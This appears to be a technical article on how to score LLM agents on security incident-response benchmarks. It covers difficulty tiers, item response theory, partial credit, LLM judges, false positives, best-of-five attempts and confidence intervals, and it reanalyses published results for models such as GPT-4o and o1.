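A task that is hard on one attempt can be much easier when several are allowed, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) points out. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing software security flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64.2% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 57.6%, but DeepSeek solved slightly more tasks at least once (73.6% against 72.8%). Anyone who bases tiers on model results should therefore publish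 the list of models and the number of attempts.

### The structure of the attack

Wang and colleagues attribute lower scores to longer and broader attack chains. They describe the easiest of their ten servers as having one entry point, a simple sequence of steps and persistence that shows up in the alerts. The hardest combine several services or programming environments with disguised persistence. This approach is attractive because a builder with the attack script could count these features before running any models.

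But Wang and colleagues described the pattern after seeing the scores, and their data fit it only loosely. The easiest server, which the attacker entered through a flaw in the logging software Log4j, involves 11 ATT&CK techniques, more than any other. Two of the four servers in the hardest group involve only three and four techniques. Wang and colleagues attribute the good scores on the Log4j server to the models' training data, which already covered this famous flaw, and that explanation is unrelated to the length of the attack.

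A single difficulty label can also hide which part of the job is hard. On one of the hardest servers, where the attacker exploited Microsoft's ASP.NET web software, the 23 models average 64.5% for detection, almost the same as their 64.8% on the Jenkins server in the middle group. For the repair plan, they average 27.9% on the ASP.NET server and 46.8% on the Jenkins server. The ASP.NET incident is therefore hard to repair but not unusually hard to investigate, and a benchmark builder would do better to assign the two tasks separate difficulty tiers.

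### Testing IRCopilot's tiers on its own results

Lin and colleagues published enough detail to check whether their tiers hold. The table shows how many sub-tasks each model completed without the IRCopilot harness, and how many machines it solved in full.

| Model | Easy (36 sub-tasks) | Medium (62) | Hard (32) | Machines solved: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.1% | 62.9% | 46.9% | 0, 1, 0 |
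| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.6% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 0, 1, 0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 2, 2, 1 |
| o1 | 86.1% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 1, 3, 1 |
| Average | 73.3% | 74.5% | 70.6% | 27%, 27%, 20% |

The averages barely support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the models do well on easy and medium machines and decline on hard ones. The average sub-task completion rate is highest on medium machines and less than four points lower on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did 13 points better on hard machines than on easy ones, and o1 improved slightly with each tier. Most of the decline comes from GPT-4. Without it, the averages are nearly flat, at 76.4% for easy machines, 77.4% for medium and 76.6% for hard.

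Only GPT-4o's score falls steadily from easy to medium to hard, and that pattern depends on how the scores are averaged. One machine, Investigating Windows, contains 22 of the 36 easy sub-tasks, so it dominates the easy score. If every machine counts equally, GPT-4o scores 78.1% on easy machines, 71.6% on medium and 72.3% on hard, so its score no longer falls from medium to hard.

The counts of fully solved machines don't support the tiers either. The five models fully solved a machine in 15 of 60 attempts, and only three of those successes were on hard machines. One more success on a hard machine would have made the hard tier's success rate equal to that of the other two tiers.

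### A larger trial with 35 machines

The tiers appear to hold better in a second trial, in which Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4o in the IRCopilot harness five times on each of 35 machines. A run succeeded only if it completed the entire incident response.

| Platform | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TryHackMe (17 machines) | 31 of 35 runs | 29 of 45 | 0 of 5 |
| XuanJi (12 machines) | 9 of 10 | 14 of 30 | 13 of 20 |
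| ZGSF (6 machines) | 10 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 50 of 55 (91%) | 55 of 90 (61%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

These counts come from Lin and colleagues' run-by-run tables. For XuanJi, their table shows four of six medium machines and three of four hard ones solved at least once in five runs, but their text reports three and two.

The difference between easy and medium is convincing. GPT-4o solved all 11 easy machines in at least three of five runs each, but failed every run on four of the 18 medium ones. The difference between medium and hard is much less convincing. There are only six hard machines, and GPT-4o solved them in 5, 5, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of five runs. If it had solved one of the last three in every run, its success rate on hard machines would have been 60%, about the same as on medium ones. On XuanJi, which supplied four of the six hard machines, it did better on hard machines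 (65%) than on medium ones (47%).

Five runs on one machine mostly measure the same thing, so thirty runs can provide less evidence than the total suggests. The number of machines in each tier is a better guide to how far to trust the result.

### Why a tier can order machines but not sub-tasks

Judging by the names and costs, all 12 machines of the original benchmark are also among the 35. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of score for GPT-4o in the harness. It completed all 36 easy sub-tasks, all 62 medium ones and 30 of the 32 hard ones, so there is almost no difference between tiers. But its whole runs succeeded 14 times out of 15 on the easy machines, 24 out of 30 on the medium ones and 5 out of 15 on the hard ones. (The sub-task counts can't be averages over the same runs, because several medium runs failed.)

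The main reason is that one impossible step makes a whole run fail but hardly affects the sub-task score. On the hard machine Where-1S-tHe-Hacker, GPT-4o completed 14 of 15 sub-tasks. It missed the question about when the attacker read a stored key, where the models looked for the wrong Windows event numbers. The sub-task score for this machine is 93%, yet none of the five runs succeeded.

Two machines can have the same average sub-task score but very different completion rates. Suppose a machine has 11 sub-tasks, the model has a 91% chance of success on each, and success on one doesn't affect the others. The model then completes the whole machine about 35% of the time (0.91 to the power of 11). If another machine has ten sub-tasks at 99% and one at 10%, the average is still about 91%, but the model completes the whole machine about 9% of the time. An expert would reasonably call the second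 machine harder because of that one sub-task.

Hard incidents also include many easy steps, such as identifying the operating system and reading the login log, which an investigator has to do however skilled the attacker was. When these steps count as much as the difficult ones, they pull the hard tier's score up towards the others. The score also depends on how the benchmark's builder divides the work, since splitting a simple step into three adds two more easy points.

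Some difficulty labels may be wrong for models. The Nacos machine is in the hard tier, but it has only six sub-tasks, and GPT-4o completed them all even without the harness. A benchmark builder who wants to know how models perform on difficult steps should rate the difficulty of each sub-task and use the machine's label only for whole-task success.

### Estimating difficulty from results

Instead of sorting tasks into three boxes, a builder can estimate a difficulty number for each one. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Its simplest version, often called the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability, θ (theta), and each task a difficulty, b:

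P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability (θ) and the task's difficulty (b). The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is 1 point above difficulty, 88% when it is 2 points above, and 27% when it is 1 point below.

The 35-machine trial is a small example. The scale needs a zero point, so we give GPT-4o in the harness an ability of 0. Each tier's difficulty is then the value of b at which the formula gives the observed success rate. With those values, the formula also predicts how a stronger model, with an ability of 1, would do.

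| Tier | GPT-4o's success rate (θ = 0) | Difficulty b | Prediction for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | −2.30 | 96% |
| Medium | 61% | −0.45 | 81% |
| Hard | 43% | 0.27 | 68% |

The step from easy to medium is 1.85 points, but the step from medium to hard is only 0.72, a difference the three labels don't show. The example is crude because it treats all the machines in a tier as equally difficult, and the hard ones clearly aren't. A proper analysis gives each machine its own b and uses results from several models.

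*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues for this approach over plain failure rates because failure rates ignore how capable the failing models are. Suppose models succeed half the time on each of two machines, but only strong models (θ = 1) tried machine A and only weak ones (θ = −1) tried machine B. The failure rates are identical, but the formula gives A a difficulty of 1 and B a difficulty of −1. If every model has tried every machine equally often, the Rasch model ranks the machines in the same order as failure rates do, and its advantage is the spacing between them.

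The computer has to estimate abilities and difficulties together, and *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) includes a short recipe for this:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0, so that the formula predicts 50% everywhere.
2. Compare the predictions with the real results. Raise a model's ability if it did better than predicted, and lower a task's difficulty if models did better on it than predicted.
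3. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

For instance, if a model was initially predicted to solve two of four machines but solved three, its ability estimate goes up. The method was originally used to compare whole benchmarks, with difficulties ranging from −1.70 for a set of school mathematics problems in several languages to 1.71 for SimpleBench.

The method has limits that matter for incident response. It can't place a task that no model solves, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. No model solved 20 of the 250 tasks in CWE-bench. The method also needs many results from models of varied ability. Lin and colleagues' 60 whole-machine results, with 15 successes, are too few to estimate five abilities and 12 difficulties with any confidence.

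Using the 130 sub-tasks instead would give more data but break one of the method's assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that these statistical models usually assume that one underlying ability drives the results and that, for a given ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. Sub-tasks in an investigation depend on each other, since an agent that never finds the attacker's address will probably also fail to find what that address downloaded. The assumption of one ability is doubtful too, because all 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested were better at finding problems than at planning repairs.

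*BRIDGE* (2026) uses a version with a second number for each task, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If this number is 0, every model has the same chance of solving the task, so the task is useless for comparison. *BRIDGE* notes that the resulting difficulties have no direct human interpretation. A SOC manager can't tell from a difficulty of 0.27 whether an incident would take an analyst twenty minutes or two days, so timing the experts is still worthwhile.

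### A check before publishing tiers

The following check takes an afternoon once the results are in, apart from the first step, which has to come before any model runs.

1. Write down the rule for each tier, have two people apply it separately, and record where they disagree.
2. Run several models of different strengths that played no part in setting the tiers.
3. Calculate whole-task success and sub-task completion for each tier, counting every machine equally. Publish the number of machines next to each percentage.
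4. Remove one machine at a time, then one platform at a time, and see whether the order of the tiers survives.
5. If it doesn't, merge the tiers that overlap, or drop the labels and publish the results machine by machine.

By this standard, IRCopilot's easy tier holds for whole-task success in the harness, but its medium and hard tiers should be merged until there are more hard machines.

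## Scoring the steps and the whole incident

One kind of score partly followed IRCopilot's difficulty tiers, but the other barely did. Readers can therefore learn little from a published percentage unless they know what the benchmark's builder counted.

Suppose a benchmark has N incident tasks. Incident task i has nᵢ sub-tasks, and the model completes cᵢ of them. The two basic scores are:

Sub-task completion rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)

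Whole-task success rate = (number of incident tasks with cᵢ = nᵢ) / N

The first formula pools all the sub-tasks, so a long incident counts for more than a short one. A builder can instead work out a percentage for each incident and average the percentages:

Per-incident average = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_N/n_N) / N

Suppose a model completes 10 of 20 sub-tasks in one incident and all five in another. Its pooled rate is 60% (15 of 25), its per-incident average is 75%, and its whole-task success rate is 50%. Pooling makes sense if the first incident involves four times as much work, but the per-incident average is fairer if the builder just divided that incident into smaller pieces.

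GPT-4o's overall score on Lin and colleagues' 12 machines is almost the same under either average, at 72.3% pooled and 73.4% averaged by machine. Success rates for whole machines are far lower. GPT-4o completed 94 of 130 sub-tasks but 3 of 12 machines (25%), and o1 completed 113 sub-tasks but 5 machines (42%).

### Failures come in clusters

GPT-4o would have solved even fewer machines if its failures had been scattered at random. The machines have 10.8 sub-tasks on average. If the model had a 72.3% chance of completing each sub-task, independently of the others, it would complete a machine of average length about 3% of the time (0.723 to the power of 10.8).

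Part of the difference between 3% and the observed 25% comes from the unequal lengths of the machines, which range from 6 to 22 sub-tasks. At 72.3% per step, the model would finish a machine with six sub-tasks 14% of the time and one with 22 less than 0.1% of the time. Averaging over the real lengths raises the estimate from 3% to 5.7%, which still leaves most of the difference unexplained. The other four models also did better than the same calculation predicts:

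| Model | Sub-tasks completed | Machines solved if failures were independent | Machines actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 of 130 | 0.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 of 130 | 0.3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 of 130 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 of 130 | 2.1 | 5 |
| o1 | 113 of 130 | 3.1 | 5 |

The failures therefore cluster on certain machines. GPT-4o made no mistakes on three machines and missed between two and seven sub-tasks on each of the other nine. One likely reason is that a model's knowledge is good for some kinds of incident and poor for others. Another is that later steps often depend on earlier ones.

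Because of this clustering, nobody can work out whole-task success from the sub-task rate. The builder has to count it separately.

GPT-4o's failures in the IRCopilot harness had the opposite pattern. Its two missed sub-tasks were on different machines, Linux 2 and Where-1S-tHe-Hacker, and it failed all five complete runs on each. It completed 14 of 15 sub-tasks on Where-1S-tHe-Hacker. If each step had an independent 14 in 15 chance of success, a complete run would succeed about 36% of the time, and all five runs would fail only about 11% of the time. A better explanation is that the model fails every time at the question about the stored key, which no model solved with or without the harness. More attempts wouldn't fix this, but knowing the right Windows event number probably would.

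### Exact answers and credit along the path

Counting completed sub-tasks requires a rule for what counts as completing one. The simplest rule is to ask for a short answer and have a program compare it with the correct one. Cybench, the collection of contest challenges by Zhang and colleagues, works this way when it uses sub-tasks. The agent gets a limited number of steps and one chance to submit an answer to each question before moving on to the next.

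Zhang and colleagues give the example of MOTP, a challenge about a login page that asks for one-time passwords. Its five sub-task questions ask which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, which code causes it, what kind of input gets past the check, and what the flag is. In one run GPT-4o answered all but the second correctly, so its sub-task score was 4/5 even though it captured the flag. They therefore keep three separate scores: the share of sub-tasks solved, success on the last sub-task after working through the others, and success on the whole challenge without any sub-task questions.

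Exact matching can also work for longer investigations if the model has to fill in fixed fields. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, a set of 51 recordings of activity on Windows and Linux machines, some with an attack and some without. A model that reports a persistence mechanism must give the ATT&CK technique and the time, and a model that reports stolen data must give the file and the time. A program can check these fields without interpreting prose, but a correct entry doesn't show that the model understood what happened.

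In ExCyTIn-Bench, an agent gets full credit for a correct final answer, and if the answer is wrong, it can still earn partial credit for each correct intermediate step. The agent searches 57 tables of logs, covering 44 days and eight attacks, to answer questions built from an incident graph, according to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security vendor. Suppose the question is which address received the stolen files, and the path runs from an alert to an account, then to a computer, then to the address. An agent that identifies the account and the computer but names the wrong address gets partial credit.

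This rule rewards real progress, but it makes averages harder to interpret. In the first published results, the average reward was 0.249 and the best model's was 0.368. A model could average 0.25 by answering a quarter of the questions correctly and earning nothing on the rest, or by earning a little credit on every question without fully answering any. The builder should publish the share of fully correct answers alongside the average reward.

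### Counting findings in a free report

SIR-Bench lets the agent write its report freely and then checks which of the expected findings are in it. Its main measure of depth, as Begimher and colleagues define it, is:

Novel finding coverage = expected novel findings in the report / all expected novel findings

A program checks whether a finding is in the report by comparing it with each claim using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. Begimher and colleagues chose this threshold after trying several because it agreed best with human annotators, at 91.3%.

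ROUGE-L is fast and always gives the same score for the same text, but it compares words rather than meaning. "The attacker created an access key for user backup" and "The attacker deleted an access key for user backup" contradict each other, but they share eight of nine words in order, so they score 0.89 and would count as a match. "A scheduled task restarts kswapd0" would get no credit if the expected finding were "root's crontab relaunches the miner". The 91.3% agreement is also probably a little optimistic, because the team measured it on the same labels it used to choose the threshold.

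The agent's verdict on whether the alert is real gets its own score and check. The evaluation starts from the assumption that no malicious activity took place, and the agent's report has to overturn this with concrete evidence beyond the alert. A report that only repeats the alert fails, even if there was an attack. This rule is sensible for real attacks but seems less demanding for false alarms, because an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating agrees with the starting assumption. Evaluation builders who use this rule should separately require evidence that the activity was innocent.

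Begimher and colleagues' agent correctly identified 97.1% of the real attacks but found less than half of what an investigator should have found about them. Its coverage of novel findings ranged from 18.0% for malicious files to 41.9% for unauthorised access. They also give 41.9% as the overall figure, but the average must be lower because the other three categories scored below that. Weighting the four categories by their number of real attacks gives about 34%.

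### Scoring a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues give most of SecRespond's 280 checkpoints two scores, one for detection and one for planning.

Detection is worth up to three points: one for finding the problem, one for citing specific evidence such as a file path or log line, and one for linking it to the correct cause. Planning is worth up to two points: one for a technically correct repair and one for completeness, which includes checking that the repair worked and considering side effects. A plan that consists only of killing the miner and deleting its file can therefore get at most one of those two points.

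Checkpoint score = points awarded / maximum points (3 for detection, 2 for planning)

Server score = average of its checkpoint scores × 100%

Three language models grade every report independently, and Wang and colleagues average their points. The table shows some of GPT-5.5's results on the miner server:

| Checkpoint | Detection (out of 3) | Planning (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining process | 3.00 | 0.33 |
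| Cron persistence | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Traces of the password-guessing tool | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SSH limit on login attempts | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Full search for persistence | 0.33 | Not scored |
| Restart and check of services | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| All 23 checkpoints | 46.7 of 69 (67.6%) | 9.3 of 34 (27.4%) |

For the mining process, all three judges gave full marks for detection, so the checkpoint score is 3/3, or 100%. For planning, one judge gave one point and the other two gave none. The average is 0.33 out of 2, or 17%.

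Six of the 23 checkpoints, such as working out when the attack happened, have no planning score because they involve nothing to repair. The judges are told never to merge the detection and planning scores into one total, but Wang and colleagues average them in their headline result for Claude Opus 4.7. Its 72.4% combines 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. The separate figures are more useful to a SOC, which may want a model only for investigation.

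### How far LLM judges agree with experts

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges make it practical to grade thousands of free-form reports, but their grades are useful only if a competent person would give similar ones.

Wang and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they compared the three judges with each other. Any two gave exactly the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.87. The GPT judge was the strictest. No judge clearly favoured its own developer's models, although all three were also among the 23 tested models.

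They then chose 60 checkpoints at random and had a security expert grade ten agents' work on each, without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between the expert's scores and the judges' was 0.96, and the average difference was 0.15 points. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, was 0.94. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert.

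This is good evidence that the judges apply the rubric much as the expert does, but with only one expert, we can't tell whether a second would have agreed as closely. Wang and colleagues also report that the expert and the judges were within one point on 98% of checkpoints. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning is scored out of 2, and a judge that always gave a 1 would never be more than one point off.

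Begimher and colleagues first tried a language model for matching the agent's claims to the expected findings, but human annotators often disagreed with its decisions, which is one reason the team switched to ROUGE-L. Wang and colleagues may have had better results with model judges because theirs have written criteria for every point, while deciding whether two differently worded claims amount to the same finding leaves more room for interpretation. Neither team tested this explanation.

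According to SentinelLABS, all four security benchmarks it reviewed use language models to write questions or grade answers, and researchers rarely question the practice. It warns that developers can tune a model to score well with a judge model whose instructions are public. It credits one of the four, Meta's CyberSecEval 3, with checking its judge against human raters.

A builder who wants to use LLM judges should have at least two experts grade the same sample. If the judge disagrees with each expert about as often as the experts disagree with each other, it is probably good enough. Begimher and colleagues report such a comparison for ROUGE-L, where agreement with the annotators (91.3%) was close to agreement between the annotators (94.2%). The sample should include reports from strong and weak models, and the builder should calculate agreement separately for detection and planning. Running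 the judge twice on the same reports is also worthwhile, because Begimher and colleagues cite research in which judges gave different scores to identical answers.

### What sub-task scores miss

Even with perfect grading, a high sub-task score can go with a badly handled incident.

**Some steps matter much more than others.** Suppose the miner incident has ten sub-tasks and a model completes nine, missing only the attacker's SSH key. It scores 90%, but the attacker can log back in. If it had missed the operating system version instead, it would also have scored 90%, but the mistake would have done almost no harm. SecRespond has the same problem, since on the miner server the limit on login attempts counts as much as the cron job that keeps the miner running.

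A builder can score the whole incident as a weighted average of the sub-task scores. The experts should agree on the weights before they see any results, so that they can't choose weights that favour a particular model. It may be simpler to mark a few sub-tasks as essential, such as removing every way the attacker could get back in, and report how often a model completes all of them.

**The questions can help the model.** In the MOTP example, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained the flaw. The next question gave away the answer by referring to the vulnerable code "used in google2fa.php". A model that gets 4/5 with this kind of help may not get far alone. SentinelLABS objects more broadly that with fixed questions, somebody has already worked out what to ask, which is often the hardest part of an analyst's job. Zhang and colleagues' separate score for unguided runs is a good remedy,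 because it measures what an agent can do without the questions.

**False positives may not lower a sub-task score.** The score counts correct findings, so a model that lists every real backdoor and also flags five legitimate programs as backdoors can still score 100%, even though analysts would lose time checking those five programs.

In one test, Anand and colleagues tested five 2025 models on recordings of five attacks and ten recordings of harmless activity. They split the recordings into chunks of up to 400 log lines and asked the models whether each chunk contained an attack. All five models detected all five attacks, so a score based only on attacks found would be the same for all of them. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12 of the 145 harmless chunks (8%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%).

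The F1 score takes both kinds of error into account and separates the models clearly:

F1 = 2 × correct reports / (2 × correct reports + false reports + missed attacks)

GPT-5 scores 10 / (10 + 12 + 0) = 0.45, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 10 / (10 + 116 + 0) = 0.08. Even GPT-5's result would be hard for a SOC to manage, because the ten harmless recordings total less than seven minutes of activity. However, half of those recordings were taken when an existing detector had raised a false alarm, so they are probably more confusing than ordinary logs.

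The choice of denominator can also make false reports look rare. In the data-theft test, Anand and colleagues divided the false reports by the number of log lines. This gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a false positive rate of only 0.04%, but the model made 22 false reports and found two real thefts, and an analyst would care about that ratio of 11 to 1.

Combining both kinds of error in one number requires deciding how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Begimher and colleagues want missed attacks to count much more. Their printed formula is 10DR / (9D + R), where D is the share of attacks detected (97.1%) and R is the share of false alarms dismissed (73.4%). It gives 0.75, but they report 0.942. Swapping D and R in the denominator gives 0.94, so they probably calculated the score as intended but printed the weights the wrong way round. The counts are a safer guide than the score. The agent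 missed 14 of 475 attacks and treated 85 of 319 false alarms as real.

**A harmful repair may barely lower a model's score.** Lin and colleagues describe no penalty for damage, so a model that completes every sub-task and also deletes the company's website would apparently succeed. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, however, the judge sets the detection score to zero if the model invents a file or a software flaw, and the planning score to zero if its plan risks losing data or interrupting a service without a warning.

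These penalties are a clear improvement, but they apply to individual checkpoints. The miner server has 17 checkpoints with a planning score, so a model might lose only 6% of the planning marks for one disastrous instruction. If it invents a backdoor that matches no checkpoint, it may lose no marks. For a model whose commands will run automatically, a builder should count harmful instructions separately and fail the whole incident if there are any. In their own prompt for the Windows servers, Wang and colleagues tell the model to write its plan as if an unattended agent would run every command immediately on a live server.

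### The case for partial credit

Despite these problems, step scores are useful for choosing between models, because whole-task success often doesn't distinguish them. None of the 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested fully handled any of the ten servers, so all of them would score 0% on whole-task success. Their detection scores, however, range from 52.4% to 79.0%.

Many Cybench challenges were too hard for the agents of 2024, and scoring only the final result would give every agent that failed a challenge the same score, however far it got. Zhang and colleagues therefore added sub-tasks, so that an agent that finds a leaked password but can't exploit a flaw scores higher than one that finds nothing.

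Partial credit also breaks ties in Lin and colleagues' results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each solved five machines, but o1 completed 113 sub-tasks and Claude completed 108. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 each solved one machine, with 76 and 85 sub-tasks respectively. The gap between o1 and Claude is small enough to be chance, especially since failures cluster, so a difference in sub-task scores doesn't always reflect a real difference between models.

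Sub-task scores are also useful for improving a harness. With the full IRCopilot harness, GPT-4o completed 128 sub-tasks. Lin and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time and counted how many of those 128 it could still complete. It completed 55 without the part that plans the investigation, 62 without the part that analyses results, and 90 without the part that writes the commands. Removing the part that checks for mistakes had the smallest effect, leaving 110 according to the reported percentage (the fraction printed next to it is wrong). They used only sub-task scores because a missing part could stop the harness from finishing any machine. Several versions might then have scored close to zero on whole machines, which would have hidden the fact that planning mattered most.

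Finally, a failed step is easier to diagnose than a failed incident. Lin and colleagues examined all 174 sub-tasks that the five models failed without the harness. The model chose a bad strategy in 74 cases, wrote a wrong command in 30, overlooked important information in 24, gave wrong guidance in 20, misread a result in 14 and lost track of earlier context in 12. A developer who saw this breakdown would work on planning first, but couldn't have identified that priority from a list of unsolved machines.

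The value of partial work depends on who finishes the job. An analyst who gets nine of 11 facts from a model can look for the other two and will probably still save time. If the model works alone and its report closes the case, nobody will look for the missing facts, so whole-task success is the better measure.

### Five attempts at each machine

Whole-task success also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the trial with 35 machines, Lin and colleagues counted a machine as solved if at least one of GPT-4o's five runs succeeded. Of the 175 runs, 118 succeeded (67%), but under this rule the model solved 28 of the 35 machines (80%). The same results give very different scores under other rules:

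| Rule for counting a machine as solved | Machines solved |
|---|---|
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| At least three of five runs succeed | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| All five runs succeed | 13 of 35 (37%) |

If a model succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A model that succeeds on 40% of its runs would solve a machine 92% of the time under the best-of-five rule, but it would succeed on all five runs only 1% of the time.

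Clustering also affects the best-of-five score. If GPT-4o had a 67% chance of success on every machine, that score would be above 99%. The actual score is 80% because GPT-4o failed all five runs on seven machines. On the other 28 machines, it succeeded in 118 of 140 runs (84%).

Lin and colleagues justify the rule by comparing the five runs to several practitioners who work separately on the same incident, only one of whom needs to succeed. The comparison leaves out how the team would know which one had succeeded. The benchmark uses an answer key to identify the successful run, but a team in a real incident would have no key, only five reports that may contradict each other.

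This isn't a serious problem for some parts of the job. If one of five proposed repairs stops the miner, the team can restart the server and see whether the miner comes back. A claim that the attacker left only two backdoors is much harder to check. The team could investigate every item in all five reports, which would catch more of the real backdoors but also include the false positives from all five.

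Best-of-five is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a model can do when an expert can check every attempt. The 67% is the relevant figure for a SOC that will run the model once per alert. The 37% is closer to what a SOC should expect if it needs the same result every time.

The best-of-five rule makes an even bigger difference on the five machines that real attackers had compromised. GPT-4o succeeded in 18 of 25 runs (72%), but under the rule it scores five out of five. Lin and colleagues publish the number of successful runs for every machine, so readers can apply whichever rule fits their use.

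## Comparing two versions: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

When a developer releases a new version of a model, a team using the old one has to decide whether the new one is better for its own work. Lin and colleagues tested two successive OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on their 12 machines. They found what looks like a clear improvement and offered an explanation for it, and their figures are detailed enough to check both.

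Both models are long out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last versions of GPT-4. The version of GPT-4o that Lin and colleagues used still runs, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. A SOC whose tools still use GPT-4o therefore needs a comparison like this one now. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

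### Six more sub-tasks in every tier

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sub-tasks | 22 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 6 | 16.7 |
| Medium sub-tasks | 39 of 62 | 45 of 62 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Hard sub-tasks | 15 of 32 | 21 of 32 | 6 | 18.8 |
| All sub-tasks | 76 of 130 | 94 of 130 | 18 | 13.8 |
| Whole machines | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 | 16.7 |

GPT-4o completed six more sub-tasks than GPT-4 in each of the medium and hard tiers. The percentage gain in the last column is almost twice as large for the hard tier because that tier has about half as many sub-tasks, not because GPT-4o progressed more on hard incidents.

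The percentage drop in failures is another reasonable measure, and it gives a different order. GPT-4 failed 14 easy sub-tasks and GPT-4o failed eight, a 43% drop. Failures fell by 26% on medium machines and 35% on hard ones, so the easy tier improved most. With so few sub-tasks, neither order is reliable. The 9-point difference between the hard and medium gains has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, even if we treat every sub-task as independent.

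### How uncertain the 13.8 points are

Lin and colleagues ran both models on all 130 sub-tasks, so it may seem odd to speak of uncertainty at all. But a SOC wants to know how the models would do on other incidents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a score p on n independent sub-tasks, it is:

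SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for GPT-4o. The standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 3.9²), or 5.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 25 points. Because the interval excludes zero, many researchers would call the improvement statistically significant.

The formula assumes that sub-tasks are independent, but they come in groups from the same machine, and the models' failures cluster on certain machines, so the real uncertainty is larger. Miller found that correcting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

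A simple way to estimate the effect is to multiply the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the average number of sub-tasks per machine (10.8 here) and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same machine. If ρ is 0, success on one sub-task doesn't help predict success on the others, and if ρ is 1, a model completes either all of a machine's sub-tasks or none.

| Correlation within a machine (ρ) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
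|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 points | 2 to 25 points |
| 0.04 | 6.9 points | 0 to 27 points |
| 0.2 | 10.1 points | −6 to 34 points |

The interval includes zero if the correlation exceeds about 0.05. Lin and colleagues' per-machine results for GPT-4o suggest a value of about 0.04. For example, GPT-4o completed eight of the 15 sub-tasks on Where-1S-tHe-Hacker, compared with the 10.8 we would expect from its overall rate of 72.3%. On most machines it came much closer to the expected number. Its results therefore cluster less by machine than its perfect scores on three machines might suggest.

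Twelve machines are too few to measure the correlation well, however, and any value from 0 to about 0.24 would fit GPT-4o's results. The value of 0.2 is therefore pessimistic but possible. The correlation cannot be estimated for GPT-4 because Lin and colleagues give its results only by tier.

Lin and colleagues' experts picked 12 machines to cover common kinds of incident, not at random. If they happened to pick incidents that suit GPT-4o, all three intervals are centred in the wrong place, and statistical methods can't correct that bias.

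### One machine against three

Whole-task success rose from one machine to three, but this is very weak evidence of a real difference between the models. Together, they succeeded in four of 24 attempts. If those four successes fell at random among the attempts, one model or the other would get at least three of them 59% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.59).

With so few machines, the formula above is unreliable even for a single score. It gives GPT-4's whole-task success rate (8%) a 95% interval from −7% to 24%, although a success rate can't be negative. In the hard tier, where GPT-4 solved none of three machines, it gives a standard error of zero, although three failures don't prove that GPT-4 would never succeed.

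Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied this problem with 80,000 simulated test results. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual formula for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues generated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions for models with known success rates, then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the percentage was lower. When the questions came in groups, Miller's correction for clustering didn't fix the problem for small samples.

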